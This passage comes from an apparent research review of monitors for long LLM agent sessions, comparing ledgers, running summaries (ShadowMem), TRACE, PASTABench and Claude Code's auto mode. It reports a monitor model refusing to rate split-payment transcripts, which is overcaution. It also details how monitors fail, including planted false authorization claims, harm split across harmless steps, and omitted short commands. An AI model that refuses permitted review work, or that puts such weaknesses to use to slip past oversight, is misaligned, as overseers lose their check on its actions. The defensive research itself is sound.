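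In the ledger method, one model fills in a form and another rates only the form. With Sonnet 4.5, this kept the gap wide for most kinds of violation even in the longest transcripts. The ledger improved the results of all seven Claude models tested, from the 3.5, 4 and 4.5 families, on the restriction test at over 50,000 tokens. It helped Haiku 3.5, the weakest, very little on the harder tests.

The extracting model still has to read the whole transcript, so only the second step is short. For three of the four kinds of violation, the extracting model also records on its form whether the agent passed or failed the check. The rating instructions assign a 1 to an explicit pass and at least a 4 to a clear violation, so the second model mostly turns a verdict into a number. The improvement therefore probably comes mainly from telling the first model exactly what to check. In *The Oversight Gap*,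 an explicit rule for comparing two values helped monitors in much the same way.

The method's main weakness is that it uses a separate extraction prompt for each kind of violation, and a real operator doesn't know in advance which kind to expect. For example, none of the four forms has a field for a command that sends access keys to an outside server.

The form for split payments has fields only for a category, a count and a list of amounts. The rating instructions omit the limit, so the second model may treat the entry as three ordinary payments. Yang and colleagues found that this neutral presentation sometimes hid the harm and led to lower suspicion ratings. Adding the limit and the total to the form might fix this.

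The experiment used neutral wording because the ordinary monitor often refused to judge split payments, apparently treating the task as a request for help with money laundering. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 100% of the time up to 40,000 tokens and 80% to 87% of the time above that, so length doesn't explain these failures.

The researchers made the harmless versions of the split-payment transcripts by deleting the inserted steps, so those versions contain no split payments. The results therefore don't show whether the ledger would also raise suspicion about three legitimate payments, such as monthly rent.

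A natural next step would be to combine the two methods by filling in a form for each piece and judging the merged forms, so that the extracting model also has a short input. Yang and colleagues did not test this.

### Summaries that grow with the session

A running summary is more flexible than a form, because the model that writes it decides what to keep. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory*, present a system called ShadowMem. Before each action of the agent, it does two things:

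1. It updates a short safety record, using the previous record and the latest step.
2. It judges the next action, using only the updated record.

In a session of 600 steps with 1,000 tokens each, a monitor that reads the full history before every action would process about 180 million tokens. With a 600-token record instead of the full history, both stages together would process about 2 million.

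Wang and colleagues tested the system on attacks in which each tool call looks harmless. In one, a user asks an agent to find a confidential strategy document, look up an outside contact and email them the document. The record showed first that the document was confidential and then that the contact worked for a possible competitor, and the judge blocked the email. The table shows results with the small open model Qwen3-4B as the monitor.

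| Monitor | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Full history, no training | 62.5% | 79.2% |
| Full history, trained | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Running summary, no training | 0% | 0% |
| Running summary, only the judge trained | 12.5% | 88.9% |
| Running summary, both steps trained | 8.3% | 94.4% |

Without training, the summary-based monitor was useless because it stopped every harmless task. After training, it did better than the monitor with the full history, but the test was probably small. The attack figures are all multiples of 1/24, which suggests 24 attacks, so the difference between 16.7% and 8.3% would be two attacks. The results show that a summary can connect separate steps, but the attacks averaged only 3.4 turns, so this is weak evidence about sessions with hundreds of steps.

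Another reason for caution is that training hardly rewards the model for keeping a detail that becomes important much later. A summary update earns a reward for each correct verdict that follows it, but a verdict k turns later counts only 0.25ᵏ as much as an immediate one. That is about 6% after two turns and about one in a million after ten.

Summaries can also be too short. When the researchers doubled the penalty for long summaries, the share of successful attacks rose from 8.3% to 20.8%. An attacker can also try to plant false statements in the record, such as a claim that the user has authorized an action. Attacks aimed at both the record and the judge succeeded 12.5% of the time against the trained system and 37.5% against the untrained one.

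Anthropic uses summaries at a larger scale to look for misuse across many sessions. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that reduces each interaction, which can have hundreds of thousands of tokens, to a few hundred. It then summarizes hundreds of these summaries together, usually for one user. This can reveal a click farm, for example, which defrauds advertisers through many ordinary clicks on a website. The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, a kind of harm that its instructions didn't list and that a ledger with fixed fields could easily have missed.

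Human reviewers rated 96% of the summaries of single interactions as accurate enough to assess harm and 98% as complete enough. These ratings cover a varied sample of interactions, so they are weaker evidence that the summary of a long coding session would mention a single 60-token command, which a generally good summary could omit.

### Evidence that is rare, delayed or harmless in isolation

The missing information may matter in different ways. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, distinguish three patterns of evidence:

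- **Sparse.** At most three short passages reveal the danger, and the rest is harmless. In one example, long medical guidance contains a few late passages about faking a fever.
- **Delayed.** The danger becomes clear only by connecting an early clue with a consequence at least four turns later.
- **Compositional.** No passage is unsafe alone, but two or more are unsafe together, as with the three payments.

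Chunking suits sparse evidence but fails on compositional evidence. It also fails on delayed evidence if the clue and the consequence are in different chunks.

TRACE instead uses two models. The first reads the whole transcript and compresses it into 16 vectors. The second then reads the transcript together with these vectors and gives a verdict. This avoids the loss of detail in a summary, but the second model's input is slightly longer than the transcript, so the method can't help if the transcript exceeds the context window.

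Hong and colleagues compared several methods, all using Qwen3-8B, on texts from LongSafety, a benchmark whose texts average about 5,400 words. The running summary is an earlier version of Wang and colleagues' system.

| Method | Misses, sparse | Misses, delayed | Misses, compositional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Fine-tuned model | 55% | 61% | 65% |
| Running summary | 50% | 64% | 67% |
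| TRACE | 39% | 37% | 39% |

The running summary missed more when the evidence was delayed or compositional. This makes sense, because it drops details before it is clear which ones will matter. TRACE compresses the text only after reading all of it, and its miss rate was about the same for all three patterns.

Even so, TRACE missed more than a third of the unsafe texts and, judging by its other scores, flagged more than a fifth of the harmless ones. The evidence also comes from fairly short texts, not from agent sessions of hundreds of thousands of tokens.

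To test whether the vectors mattered, the researchers replaced them with vectors from another text of similar length and with the same correct verdict. Accuracy on a separate benchmark fell from 92% to 82%, so the second model was using information about the particular text, not just benefiting from extra input.

As the context grew to more than 8,000 words, TRACE's safety score fell only from 79% to 76%, while the running summary's fell from 78% to 55%. But the researchers had put the most relevant paragraphs first, so longer versions mainly added less relevant text at the end, which is easier to handle than evidence scattered through a session.

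A monitor that sees only the beginning of a dangerous sequence can also react too early. *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models as monitors on 1,139 transcripts in which danger builds up gradually. In one, a warning marks certain files as critical, and the agent later skips the confirmation step and deletes them. At every turn, the monitor read everything so far and could stop the agent. On average, the models stopped the agent before the first sign of danger in 47% of the transcripts. The best model, GPT-4o, stopped the agent at the right time and named the right risk in 41%. Frequent checks on partial transcripts can therefore cause many false alarms, even when the monitor sees everything up to that point.

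### Checking single actions and sub-agents

Anthropic's auto mode checks each action separately, both in the main session and inside each sub-agent. It also runs a check when a task is delegated and another when the sub-agent returns a result. The first can block the task, but the second can only add a warning because the sub-agent has already finished its work.

The monitor's input still grows with the session, but more slowly, because it contains only user messages and tool calls. When Anthropic added the agent's prose and the tool results, the monitor became worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. With only the tool calls, the monitor had the fewest misses, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

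In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the action as dangerous but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who writes "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Shortening the input can't solve this problem if it removes what the user said.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives some encouraging evidence about session length. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, one approval request in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 14% of these commands, and auto mode blocked 89%. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's block rate stayed flat. But every command was dangerous by itself, so the study doesn't measure how well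 auto mode detects harm spread over several actions. An agent may also make far more than 50 approval requests in a session of several days.

Adding a few relevant facts to the short input can help. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding transcripts. Anthropic then changed the monitor, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. The miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. A command that uploads code can be routine if the repository is private, but it is a leak if the repository is public. The monitor can't always tell whether the repository is public, even from the whole transcript, but a program can look this up.
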